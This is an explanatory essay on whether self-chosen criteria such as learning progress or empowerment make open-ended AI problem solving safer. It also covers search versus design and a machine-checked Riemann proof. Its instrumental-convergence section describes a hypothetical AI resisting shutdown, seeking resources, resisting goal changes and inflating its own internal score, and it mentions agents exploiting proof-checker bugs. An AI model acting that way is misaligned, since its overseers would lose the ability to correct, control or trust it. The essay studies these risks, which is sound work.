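# Self-directed usefulness criteria and the safety of open-ended problem solving

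## What internal criteria are and why they might be safer

Most AI systems work on problems that people choose for them. An engineer picks a target, such as labelling images correctly or winning at Go, defines a score for it, and trains the system until it scores well. A smaller group of systems choose their own problems, using a measure of what is worth doing that they compute from their own state or judgement, and work on whatever rates highest. Researchers have studied such measures since the early 1990s, usually under the name intrinsic motivation, and interest has grown quickly now that language models can propose tasks and judge them.

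### The basic terms

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents using a reward, a number given after each action. Training shifts the policy toward actions that bring more reward. An agent that plans also has a horizon, which is how far into the future it considers consequences when it chooses. An external objective is a goal or score that someone sets for the system before it starts work. An internal criterion is the system's own measure of what is worth doing.

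An AI system with an automated chemistry laboratory can order reagents, run experiments and read the results. If its owners ask for a catalyst that works at room temperature, it can choose whichever experiment seems most likely to help find one. Without an assigned problem, it needs some other way to decide what to do first. The same is true of a system with access to all published mathematics and a program that checks proofs.

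Four internal criteria could guide the system's choices. Under learning progress, the system chooses the experiments on which its errors are falling, or its competence is rising, fastest. Compression progress is the number of bits saved when a better model shortens the description of all the data seen so far, so the system looks for results that lead to better models. An interestingness model, usually a language model, predicts which experiments people would find new and worthwhile. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much the system's actions can influence what it will observe later, so a system that follows it moves toward situations that keep its options open.

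Two questions matter for every internal criterion. The first is whether it leads a system to build things from parts that the system and others understand, as a designer does, or merely to try candidates until one scores well. The second is whether it gives a system that plans ahead its own reasons to survive, gather resources, control its surroundings or deceive itself.

### Open-endedness

People want the unsupervised laboratory to keep producing results that they can follow. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formalized this in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, which defines a system as open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a program, a proof, a task or a plan. The observer watches the artifacts and maintains a statistical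 model that predicts later ones, and a loss function measures how wrong each prediction is.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, restate the two conditions as inequalities. In a shorter notation, let $e(s,u)$ be the average loss when an observer who has seen everything up to time $s$ predicts the artifact that arrives at a later time $u$. The average runs over the randomness in the system and the observer. Novelty requires that

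$$\text{for all } s<u \text{ there is some } v>u \text{ with}\quad e(s,v) > e(s,u)$$

and learnability requires that

$$\text{for all } r<s<u:\quad e(s,u) < e(r,u).$$

In the first inequality, the observer's model is frozen as it is today. Whatever artifact appears next month, a later one will be harder for that model to predict. In the second, the observer keeps learning, and any future artifact becomes easier to predict as the observer sees more of what came before it.

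Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder, so the papers are novel. Reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the next one, so they are also learnable. The same definition applies to the chemistry system and its reports.

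Random noise fails the test, either because it stops being novel or because it isn't learnable. A television showing static is learnable at first, but once the observer has learned the distribution of the static, nothing on the screen is novel. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, the screen is novel again but no longer learnable, because the old channels carry no information about the next one.

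The learnability condition is so strict that one week of work on an unrelated subject would break it, because the observer's predictions would be no better than before. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which extra history only has to improve predictions with high probability. Real systems also stop being open-ended. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns across some 25 billion variants of simulated tasks, began to plateau after about a month of training, so it counts as open-ended only over that span.

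The definition is relative to the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play at Go would find nothing novel in successive versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program. An average human player would find plenty that was novel, but would eventually be unable to learn from them. For safety, this means that a system whose results people can no longer follow is no longer open-ended for them, even if it still is for an observer with a better memory.

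The observer can also be part of the system. Hughes and colleagues call it a proxy observer when its judgments guide what the system does next, and an internal criterion is roughly this. The two inequalities don't guarantee that what is learnable for the proxy will be learnable for people outside the system.

### Why almost any goal supplies a reason to survive

The case for not assigning the laboratory a problem starts from the worry that even a harmless assignment could lead to harmful behavior. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully, because certain tendencies will appear in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". The standard example, which Omohundro (2009) sets out at length in *AGI-08 Talk*, is a chess-playing robot that chooses whichever actions it expects to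 lead to the most good chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so if it can foresee a shutdown and is able to prevent it, it will expect to play more good chess by doing so.

The argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death or that anyone programmed it to want to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that a nine-year-old nephew easily follows the reasoning. Omohundro also applies it to other cases. The robot should try to get more resources if they would lead to better chess, and it should resist a change of goal that would lead to less chess. These are instrumental incentives, which are reasons to seek something because it helps with whatever else the agent seeks.

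In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this point as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. Most people, for example, file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling a drive to do so.

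Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to keep using resources. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still use extra resources to count them again, because each count makes it slightly more certain that there are 32. The gains shrink with every check, but the agent keeps checking if it has nothing better to do and the checks use up nothing it values. A chemistry system assigned to find a catalyst could keep confirming its result in the same way.

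The thesis has conditions. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends into the future. The argument for gathering resources depends on whether they are worth the effort, and they may not be for an agent with strong rivals or poor technology. Omohundro notes that the reasoning doesn't apply to "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. Even so, an agent with almost any lasting goal has *some* reason to survive and gather resources, though other considerations can outweigh it.

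### Nothing to force the world into

In its strongest form, the hope is that a system with no assigned task would have no end state to force on the world. A system assigned to find a catalyst does have one, and a supervisor with an off switch, a limited budget and another team's booking of the equipment all stand in its way. Without the assignment, if someone closed one line of experiments, another would do nearly as well, so the system would gain little by fighting the closure. When a topic stopped yielding anything, it would move on instead of checking its answer thousands of times. It would meet its criteria by learning how the world works, which mostly leaves the world as it was.

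Rohin Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) supports part of this. Shah disputes the assumption, common in writing on AI risk, that a superintelligent system must be maximizing some function over the long term. People often defend this assumption with coherence arguments, which show that others can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. Shah points out that these arguments constrain agents that have preferences but don't show that an agent must have any. A programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching through the options and rating their consequences. Shah's proposals include a system that follows instructions with enough common sense to accept new ones, and a collection of AI services that each work on a bounded task, such as an hour of planning, and then stop.

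Shah concedes that economic efficiency probably makes goal-directed systems the default, and does not claim to know how to build the alternatives. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives another reason to expect goal-directed systems. Grace accepts that even a creature twitching on the ground maximizes some utility function, namely one that values exactly those twitches, but argues that coherence can make goal-directed behavior more likely without ruling out the alternatives. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for the morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. If the program prefers money to nothing, both it and its makers have a reason to repair its preferences, and such repairs tend to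 produce something more like a goal-directed agent. Grace does not know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans have stayed incoherent despite hundreds of thousands of years of it.

Internal criteria have a more direct problem. Shah's argument covers systems that do not rate consequences, but a planner with an internal criterion does rate them. It predicts how much learning, compression or influence each of several courses of action would bring, and picks the one that would bring the most. A criterion that a system maximizes is itself a goal. Omohundro's reasoning about chess therefore also applies to learning. A system that plans to learn has a reason to stay on, because it would learn nothing once switched off.

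The lack of an end state also helps less than it first seems to. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent that calculates the decimals of pi indefinitely. This goal has no end state, yet Bostrom argues that it would often give the agent reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. A system left to explore all of mathematics by itself is uncomfortably similar to this agent.

I̶nternal criteria may even add a difficulty.

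Omohundro describes a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of games won. The robot can do this by increasing the count directly, without playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by what should happen in the world, which is harder to do when the system computes the measure from its own state.

The case for the safety of internal criteria is strongest when the system plans only a short way ahead. Suppose the laboratory system compares how quickly its errors fell on each topic last week and works today on the topic where they fell fastest. Its calculation doesn't include any future in which someone might switch it off, so it has no reason to prevent that. A system that used the same criterion to plan ten years ahead would have a reason. The choice of criterion may also matter for safety, because empowerment makes influence over future observations the goal,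 while learning progress makes it at most a means.

Giving up the fixed objective might remove a reason for a system to fight its supervisors, but it also makes the system's behaviour harder for them to predict. Sheth and colleagues observe that a fixed reward gives outsiders some basis for prediction, because they can expect high-reward behaviour more often than low-reward behaviour. An open-ended system lacks that stabilizing objective.

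### What the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, what the agent pursues

So far the argument has assumed that the system acts on the criterion its designers chose. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels of objectives and incentives, which can differ. The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, including the unspoken wish that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agent, if it can learn, in effect pursues.

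In ordinary training, the ideal objective and the explicit incentive are close: someone who wants a good classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which creative pressures will eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as an example and suppose that its ideal objective was beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, which doesn't mention intelligence, yet it produced human intelligence. Humans don't pursue survival or reproduction single-mindedly. They have hunger and sexual desire, which served reproduction in their ancestors' environment, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and many use birth control.

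The same could happen in the laboratory. Its designers want useful and harmless chemistry, and they train the system by rewarding learning progress. The resulting agent might pursue something that merely accompanied learning progress during training, such as access to new instruments, and keep pursuing it after it has stopped learning from them. The argument about survival applies to whatever the trained agent plans for. Writing learning progress into a planner may therefore produce a quite different agent from using it as a training reward, though the designers would call both agents curious.

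Most work on AI safety treats a gap between an agent's incentives and its own aims as a fault to close, but Ecoffet and colleagues are less sure. People used their reason to question the desires that evolution gave them, and much of what they value, including justice and art, would disappear if they organized society purely to maximize reproduction. Perhaps designers should also want agents that outgrow their incentives. The weakness of this example is that humans are judging the result by their own values. Birth control is a failure if the measure is reproduction, and the designers of an agent that outgrew its incentives would likewise have no assurance that its new aims would include theirs.

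## How search and design differ as ways of solving problems

An engineer who needs a bridge starts with steel and concrete, whose properties are well known, and works out how to combine them. A company that needs a program to tell cats from dogs usually collects labelled pictures, defines a score, and has a computer adjust the millions of numbers that control a neural network's behavior until the score is high. In *Search versus design*, the AI safety researcher Flint (2020) calls the first method design and the second search. Flint argues that people can trust a complicated artifact only if they understand how it works, and that search mostly produces artifacts they can't understand. A system that picks its own problems could solve them by either method.

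### Construction and factorization

In Flint's account, design alternates between construction and factorization. Construction means putting existing materials together until something works. Factorization means reorganizing the result into separate parts, each with a short description that lets people use the part without remembering its details. A programmer may begin by writing everything in one long function and running it to see how the pieces behave, then move some of the lines into a separate function, with a note that it finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve from any starting point. After that, people usually need to remember only the note, and they can use the new function in further construction.

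Each activity goes wrong without the other. Too much construction produces a system like a house where electricians keep adding cables and never remove the old ones. A software team factorizes too much when it designs an elaborate set of parts before building anything. The parts then fit the problem badly, because the team learns what its materials do through construction, and nobody can picture a complex system accurately enough to skip that step.

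Like design, search involves construction, but it follows construction with evaluation and never factorizes. In machine learning, evaluation means computing the network's score and the direction in which small changes to its numbers would improve that score. Construction means taking a small step in that direction. Flint expects the results to be unwieldy because most possible things are unwieldy. For example, very few of all possible valid Python programs would pass a code review. Even a network that was well organized when training began would probably become less so, since nothing in the loop rewards organization.

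This counting argument is weaker if tidy parts improve the score. Flint allows for one such case, in which limited space in the genome leads natural selection to favor separate parts to some extent. Finding out how far trained networks have understandable parts requires experiments.

### What makes an artifact comprehensible

Flint defines a helpful story as a simple and accurate story about an artifact. Simple means convenient for a human mind, not necessarily short. Most people reason easily about complicated social situations but struggle with rings in abstract algebra, though a ring takes far fewer symbols to describe. A story is accurate if people can treat the artifact as if it were that simple without being harmed or surprised.

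An abstraction layer is an artifact together with a helpful story about it. With database software, for example, programmers talk about adding a row to a table and rarely need to know which bits change in the computer's memory.

A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction joining them. Without this limit, a million lines of tangled code connecting three tidy functions would count as comprehensible.

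A car is a comprehensible artifact. Its owner can drive it by following a few simple rules, and a mechanic can take out the engine, which has its own simple description and its own parts. The network that tells cats from dogs is an abstraction layer, because "put in a picture, get back a label and a probability" is a useful description of it. But it isn't a comprehensible artifact, because people don't know how to divide it into parts that have their own descriptions. Good instructions for using something therefore don't show that anyone understands it.

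### Sorting a list of numbers

Flint's main example is a program that sorts integers from smallest to largest. Suppose someone who has never heard of a sorting algorithm needs such a program, and one wrong output would kill many living beings. They could train a neural network. The problem suits training unusually well, because the trainer knows exactly what "sorted" means, can generate unlimited examples, and knows what inputs to expect.

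Even if the network then passed every test, Flint would still be very uneasy about using it. The tests only covered lists up to some length and integers up to some size, and passing them doesn't show what the network does beyond those limits. To trust it, Flint would do the factorization that training left out, by going through the network's layers, writing down fragments of ordinary code for what each piece seemed to do, assembling the fragments into an algorithm and checking that algorithm.

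The other option is to write the algorithm. A simple sorting algorithm takes numbers from a list one at a time and inserts each where it belongs in a pile. A pile with one number is in order, and inserting a number in the right place keeps the pile in order. The final pile is therefore in order for a list of any length, including lists that nobody has tested.

The stakes in the example are artificial. A sensible engineer would avoid building a system in which one sorting mistake is fatal, and a well-tested network is good enough for many jobs. The example also favors design because it uses a problem that people know how to solve directly. In 2020 nobody could hand-write a program that recognized cats as well as a trained network did. Computers can speed up search, but design is still limited by how fast people think, and Flint presents the lack of automated design as the central difficulty.

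### A goal that becomes clearer during the work

To compare this model with practice, Flint spent about five hours over three days writing a small program to set up projects on Google's cloud service from a single configuration file. Every ten minutes, Flint stopped to note the current problem and how the work was going.

The work felt little like searching, since Flint mostly followed familiar recipes and looked up details. When the service returned an error code that normally means "forbidden", Flint spent some time changing how the program logged in. Flint then ran the half-finished program, printed the replies, and found that the service also returns this code for a project that doesn't exist yet. A failed candidate in a search usually yields only a low score, but this failure corrected Flint's false belief about what the code meant.

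The goal also changed during the work. Flint settled the layout of the configuration file while writing the code that reads it, and decided what to do if the file named no billing account while writing the code that links accounts. Writing the program therefore helped Flint work out what it should do. This is one programmer's report on one routine task, and Flint notes that optimization may have happened unconsciously, or during the previous year, when the need for the program kept coming up.

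Pure search can't work this way, because it needs an objective before it can evaluate the first candidate. An internal criterion only partly removes that requirement. The designers of the unsupervised chemistry laboratory don't have to ask for a catalyst, but they do have to choose a criterion, such as a formula for learning progress, that stays fixed while the system works. If the system generates thousands of random experiments and keeps whichever gives the most learning progress, it is still searching. It could instead use learning progress to choose a topic, then work out what a good result would be as it learned more about the chemistry.

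Flint's essay doesn't include a checklist, but four questions for judging any problem-solving process can be drawn from it:

- Is the objective fixed in advance, or does the work refine it?
- Does the process separate what it builds into parts and reuse them?
- Does a simple and accurate explanation arise together with the artifact?
- Do candidates come from understanding, or from trial and error on a large scale?

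The answers needn't agree. Evolution reuses parts, for example, but it relies on mass trial and provides no explanation.

### Search inside design

One objection to separating design from search is that designers also search. An engineer imagines several brackets and rejects most of them. Vaniver, commenting on Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), observed that design normally contains search, at least in the imagination. A researcher may also choose a standard network component "by design" even though the research community originally settled on it by trying many alternatives.

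AlphaZero shows how hard it can be to classify a system as search or design. It combines a trained network with a procedure, written by programmers, that looks ahead through possible moves. Vaniver noted that its successor MuZero, which uses search where AlphaZero relies on design, plays only somewhat better, and Flint took from this the idea that AlphaZero is a hybrid of design and search. Another commenter replied that OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, learned through a training algorithm that people had designed, so it would also be a hybrid, as would many other proposed systems. The designed part of AlphaZero is also itself a tree search, so removing that search would leave the trained network, which is the "pure search" part. Vaniver accepted that perhaps only biological evolution is search at every level, but maintained that a design, unlike something a search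 happens to find, comes with an explanation of why it will work.

Asking the four questions about one part of a system at a time resolves much of this dispute. Programmers can explain why looking ahead improves AlphaZero's play. But nobody programmed how its network evaluates positions, so explaining those evaluations requires studying the trained network.

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization differently, into selection and control. A selection process, such as training a network, can try any candidate and get feedback on each one, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world, and every action matters because it affects what the missile can do next. A chess program is a control process with selection inside it, since it has one game to play but considers many moves before making each one.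 Demski calls the distinction informal and admits to being somewhat confused about it.

The distinction is still useful for systems that choose their own work. The chemistry system can compare a thousand imagined experiments with little computation, but real experiments use up reagents and can permanently damage instruments. A method that is harmless for selection inside a model may therefore be dangerous when used to choose actions by trying them. This is true whether or not people can understand the system, so the difference between search and design doesn't capture everything that matters for safety.

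Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in the discussion of Flint's reply. Byrnes studies a possible AI architecture in which people write the learning algorithm by hand and can read it, and he reports that all the problems of making such a system safe remain very hard. People may fully understand the system at first, but once it has read a book, it contains ideas that nobody put there and that the learning algorithm found by search. Flint agreed that people can design the architecture, but that a capable system will very likely still search for explanations of what it observes and for plans to reach its goals. Flint therefore claims only that design should have a part in building the architecture, not that it would make the resulting agent safe.

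### Rewarding a model for being explainable

Flint is wary of explanations that people fit to a finished network, because nothing made the network easy to explain. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that such methods can become part of training. *Transparency Trichotomy* explains the distinction behind this reply. People can inspect a finished model, reward it for transparency during training, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand. If an inspection tool can measure how understandable a model is, trainers can add that measurement to the objective, and the search will favor understandable models. Goodfire's *Intentional design*, which compares training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket, is a current argument for guiding training with interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks.

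An experiment that Flint discusses shows one way this can fall short. Mike Wu and colleagues trained networks for medical diagnosis with an extra reward when a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, could approximate their outputs. On one task the tree agreed with its network on 85–90% of test cases. The tree can't explain the network's outputs in the remaining cases, which are the ones a doctor would most want explained. The reward also depended only on the outputs, so the network didn't have to work anything like the tree.

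Christiano's worry is more general. In the example from Flint's reply, people who have machine learning but not Newton's laws train a model to predict where the planets will be and to describe what makes them move. They can check the predictions against the sky but have nothing to check the description against, so they reward brief, plausible descriptions and may end up with a model that is good at producing those. A commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy* makes the same point about proxies for understanding, which tend to stop tracking what people care about once a search optimizes them.

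Hubinger's reply weakens the claim that search *must* ignore comprehensibility. The difficulty then becomes measuring whether an explanation is true, and a convincing but false explanation could be worse than none.

### Trust without comprehension

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and its proof severely tests the claim that people can trust only what they understand. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no accompanying paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, though no human had read it through. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we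 don't even know why the theorem is true".

The certification covered four points. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written by different programmers, then accepted the proof.

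Such a checker tests only whether each step follows by the rules of logic, so it works equally well on an elegant proof and a hideous one. People need to understand the statement and have grounds to trust the checker, and can leave the millions of lines in between unread. That contradicts Flint's claim in its general form. In the sorting example, let $f$ be the trained network and $x$ any list of integers. The whole requirement is that $y=f(x)$ satisfies

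$$y_1\le y_2\le\dots\le y_n \quad\text{and}\quad y \text{ is a rearrangement of } x.$$

A checked proof of this would cover lists of every length, even if the network were as hard to understand as before. But the requirement has to be complete. If it left out the second half, a program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would satisfy it, and a checker would correctly accept the proof.

Mistakes of this kind occur in practice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives a natural-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The post also looks at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code the month before. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Sometimes the statement alone takes a lot of reading. A machine-checked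 classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

Checkers can have faults too, and AI agents became good at finding them in 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that, in response, Lean now includes a checker with a machine-checked proof of consistency, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Bugs could remain in the software that compiles and runs this checker, so Lean also includes a version in a second programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur.

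After a proof has been checked, someone still has to find the explanation. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that volunteers' first attempts to shorten the proof cut only about a fifth of its length. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one, and reports that the compact edition passed every check. Dehaye found that more than 2,000 further contributions barely shortened the readable edition, perhaps because no small change could help much by then. Reorganizing the whole proof had shortened it more than small cuts could, which is roughly what Flint's account of factorization would suggest. The shortest version isn't the easiest to follow,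 though, since the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

The answers to the four questions are mixed for the original proof. Its objective had been fixed since 1859. It has separate parts. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code and that the rest builds the tools for it. No helpful story came with the proof. It is harder to tell whether its steps came from understanding or mass trial. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to the brute force that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. However, Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a news report that describes months of repeated work under expert guidance.

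Some philosophers think a result like this misses the purpose of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people understanding. Their objection is about what deserves to be called a proof. The hypothesis is true either way, and the checked code is enough for anyone who only needs to know whether it is true.

Few engineering problems can be specified as completely as a theorem. The chemistry laboratory's engineers could prove that its software never sends a command to heat a vessel above 80 degrees. To prove that the vessel itself never gets hotter than that, they would also have to assume that the heater and sensors behave as their model predicts. They couldn't specify "useful and harmless chemistry" as precisely, and a proof about temperature would not rule out a poisonous product. An explanation of how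 a new compound works helps because a chemist who reads it may notice a danger that nobody had thought to exclude. Flint's five-hour program suggests that incomplete specifications are normal, since even its author settled parts of the goal only while writing it.

A system that chooses its own problems in mathematics is in a better position, because Lean can check every proof it produces. The system still needs an internal criterion for which theorems are worth proving, since Lean checks only whether a proof is correct.

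## Learning progress as a guide to what to work on

One of the oldest internal criteria is prediction error, the gap between what the system predicted and what it observed. A large error suggests there is something to learn, so the system explores where its predictions are worst.

### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Rewarding an agent for prediction error works when everything it can observe is predictable in principle. If some of it is random, the agent gets stuck. For example, it can't learn to predict the next frame of television static, so its error stays high and it keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

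Prediction error can persist even when its source isn't random. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce follows ordinary mechanics, but the robot can't predict it without exact knowledge of its own body and the wall, which it lacks. If it seeks prediction error, it will keep hitting the wall. The same criterion would reward an automated chemistry laboratory for repeating its most violent reactions.

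Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, measured the effect in Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a secret row of coloured pegs and learns how many were right. They trained one policy to seek surprising feedback, and in the ordinary game it did almost as well as a policy trained to find the code. They then made one colour unreliable: whenever a guess included it, the game swapped that peg for a random one before giving feedback. The surprise-seeking policy now learned less about the code than a policy that guessed at random, while policies that sought learning progress still did well.

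### Measuring learning instead of error

Learning progress is the rate at which the error falls. Let $e_i(t)$ be the system's average error on task $i$ during period $t$. Then

$$LP_i(t) = e_i(t-1) - e_i(t).$$

Suppose the chemistry system has three kinds of yes-or-no question to work on, and its error is the share it gets wrong. The system already knows which liquids will turn an indicator red. It can't predict whether the last, flickering digit of a balance will be odd. It is beginning to learn at which temperatures a new reaction works.

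| Task | Error in period 1 | Error in period 2 | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Last digit (random) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| New reaction (learnable) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A system that follows prediction error spends its time on the flickering digit, while one that follows learning progress studies the reaction until the error stops falling.

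Many tasks involve doing something rather than predicting something. For these, let $c_i(t)$ be the system's competence, usually its chance of success. Competence progress is then

$$CP_i(t) = c_i(t) - c_i(t-1).$$

Information gain measures a change in beliefs. If the system gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h)$ before an observation $x$ and $p(h\mid x)$ afterwards, the gain in bits is

$$IG(x) = \sum_h p(h\mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h\mid x)}{p(h)}.$$

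Elmoznino and colleagues use this quantity to show exactly what is wrong with seeking surprise. Measure the surprise of an observation as $-\log_2 p(x)$, so that less probable observations are more surprising. On average,

$$\text{surprise} = \text{information gain} + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew which hypothesis was true. Tossing a coin that the system knows to be fair gives one bit of surprise every time, all of it noise. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the first toss also gives one bit of surprise, but all of it is information gain. Later tosses give neither.

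Information gain is the better-founded measure, but computing it requires a probability for every hypothesis about how the world works, which is rarely feasible. Learning progress requires only a record of past errors. However, *The Curious U*, a review of theories about knowledge and curiosity, points out that learning progress has no single agreed formula. Researchers choose how long a period lasts and whether a decline counts, and both choices matter.

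### From one robot to a list of 25,000 goals

Elmoznino and colleagues trace learning progress to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Using it on a robot with several possible activities exposed a flaw in the simplest version. That version compares the robot's error now with its error a moment ago, even if the robot has changed activity in between. If a system turned from the flickering digit to the indicator, its error would fall from 0.50 to 0.02. This looks like nearly five times the progress it made on the reaction, though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues observe that such a robot will concentrate on switching between activities.

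Their solution was to measure progress separately for each kind of situation. The robot stores its experiences and keeps splitting them into groups of similar situations, called regions. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. Before acting, the robot considers a set of possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and usually picks the one whose region has had the largest recent fall in error. Sometimes it acts at random instead, so that it keeps discovering new regions. Oudeyer and colleagues had the robot consider only the progress expected from its next action, so it has no reason to protect its own future.

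They tested this on a simulated robot that could steer, make sounds and sense its distance from a toy. Sounds in one range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Sounds in a second range stopped the toy, and the distance then depended on how the robot moved. Sounds in a third range made the toy move at random. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, concentrated on the easy sounds, and then moved to the ones that stopped the toy. It mostly avoided the random range. Over 100 runs, it learned the difficult but learnable part about 2.6 times faster than a robot that chose at random. In a typical run, however, the robot that chose at random was ahead for the first 3,000 actions, because the other was still concentrating on the easy sounds.

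A robot with a few knobs can divide its experience into regions, but goals written in ordinary language are harder to sort. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, applied learning progress to a small language model acting in a text game called Little-Zoo. A goal there is an instruction together with a set of objects, and growing a lion, for example, depends on first having water to grow plants. The agent repeats five steps:

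1. **Propose goals.** The experiments draw 25,000 from about 20 million possible combinations. Four fifths are impossible because something necessary is missing, and only one in a thousand involves growing a carnivore.
2. **Estimate progress.** A second copy of the language model reads a goal and predicts the agent's chance of success. The agent compares this prediction with that of an older saved version: $|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g)|$.
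3. **Sample a goal.** Goals with more estimated progress are more likely to come up. The agent begins by choosing entirely at random and gradually reduces the random share to 20%.
4. **Practise.** The agent attempts the goal and either succeeds or fails.
5. **Update.** The result trains both the agent and the predictor. Because the predictor works from the wording of goals, a success at growing one plant also raises its estimate for others.

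After 500,000 attempts, this was the only method without expert help that reached 90% success on all four kinds of achievable goal. On new goals, the predictor's estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and so had no data on new ones.

A method that used groups of goals defined by the researchers learned even faster than MAGELLAN. The researchers had put all the impossible goals in one group, so the method could discard them together, whereas MAGELLAN kept selecting them when it chose goals at random. People also wrote the game and its list of goals, so the agent did less on its own than the phrase "sets its own goals" suggests. The language model has only 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

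### How people and language models choose

Learning progress began as an engineering device, but people seem to use something like it. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) showed 382 people four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which food each monster liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random answers. After practicing with every family, each person made 250 guesses, freely choosing a family before each one. The researchers told about half the participants to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the others no goal.

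The people preparing for a test spent 37% of their guesses on the random family, against 23% for the others, much like a learner caught by the noisy-TV problem. Still, 88 of these 196 people mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who had no goal. The instruction pushed people away from easy work, which helped many of them, but it also led some to work on something they could never learn.

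Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices. The appeal of a family was a weighted sum of two quantities, the person's recent success rate and the recent change in that rate:

$$U = w_{PC}\times PC + w_{LP}\times LP.$$

This model fit the choices of more than 70% of participants better than a model with only one of the two quantities, even after a penalty for the extra weight. Among people whose choices mostly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mostly sought low success rates.

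The comparison doesn't show that following progress caused the better results, because the researchers sorted people into these groups by the choices they had made. The average weight on progress was also close to zero and varied widely, so many people probably moved away from families on which they were improving. The experiment is better evidence that people notice their progress than that most of them pursue it. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) found a clearer preference. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning quickly there, though they also chose new environments partly for how unfamiliar those environments looked.

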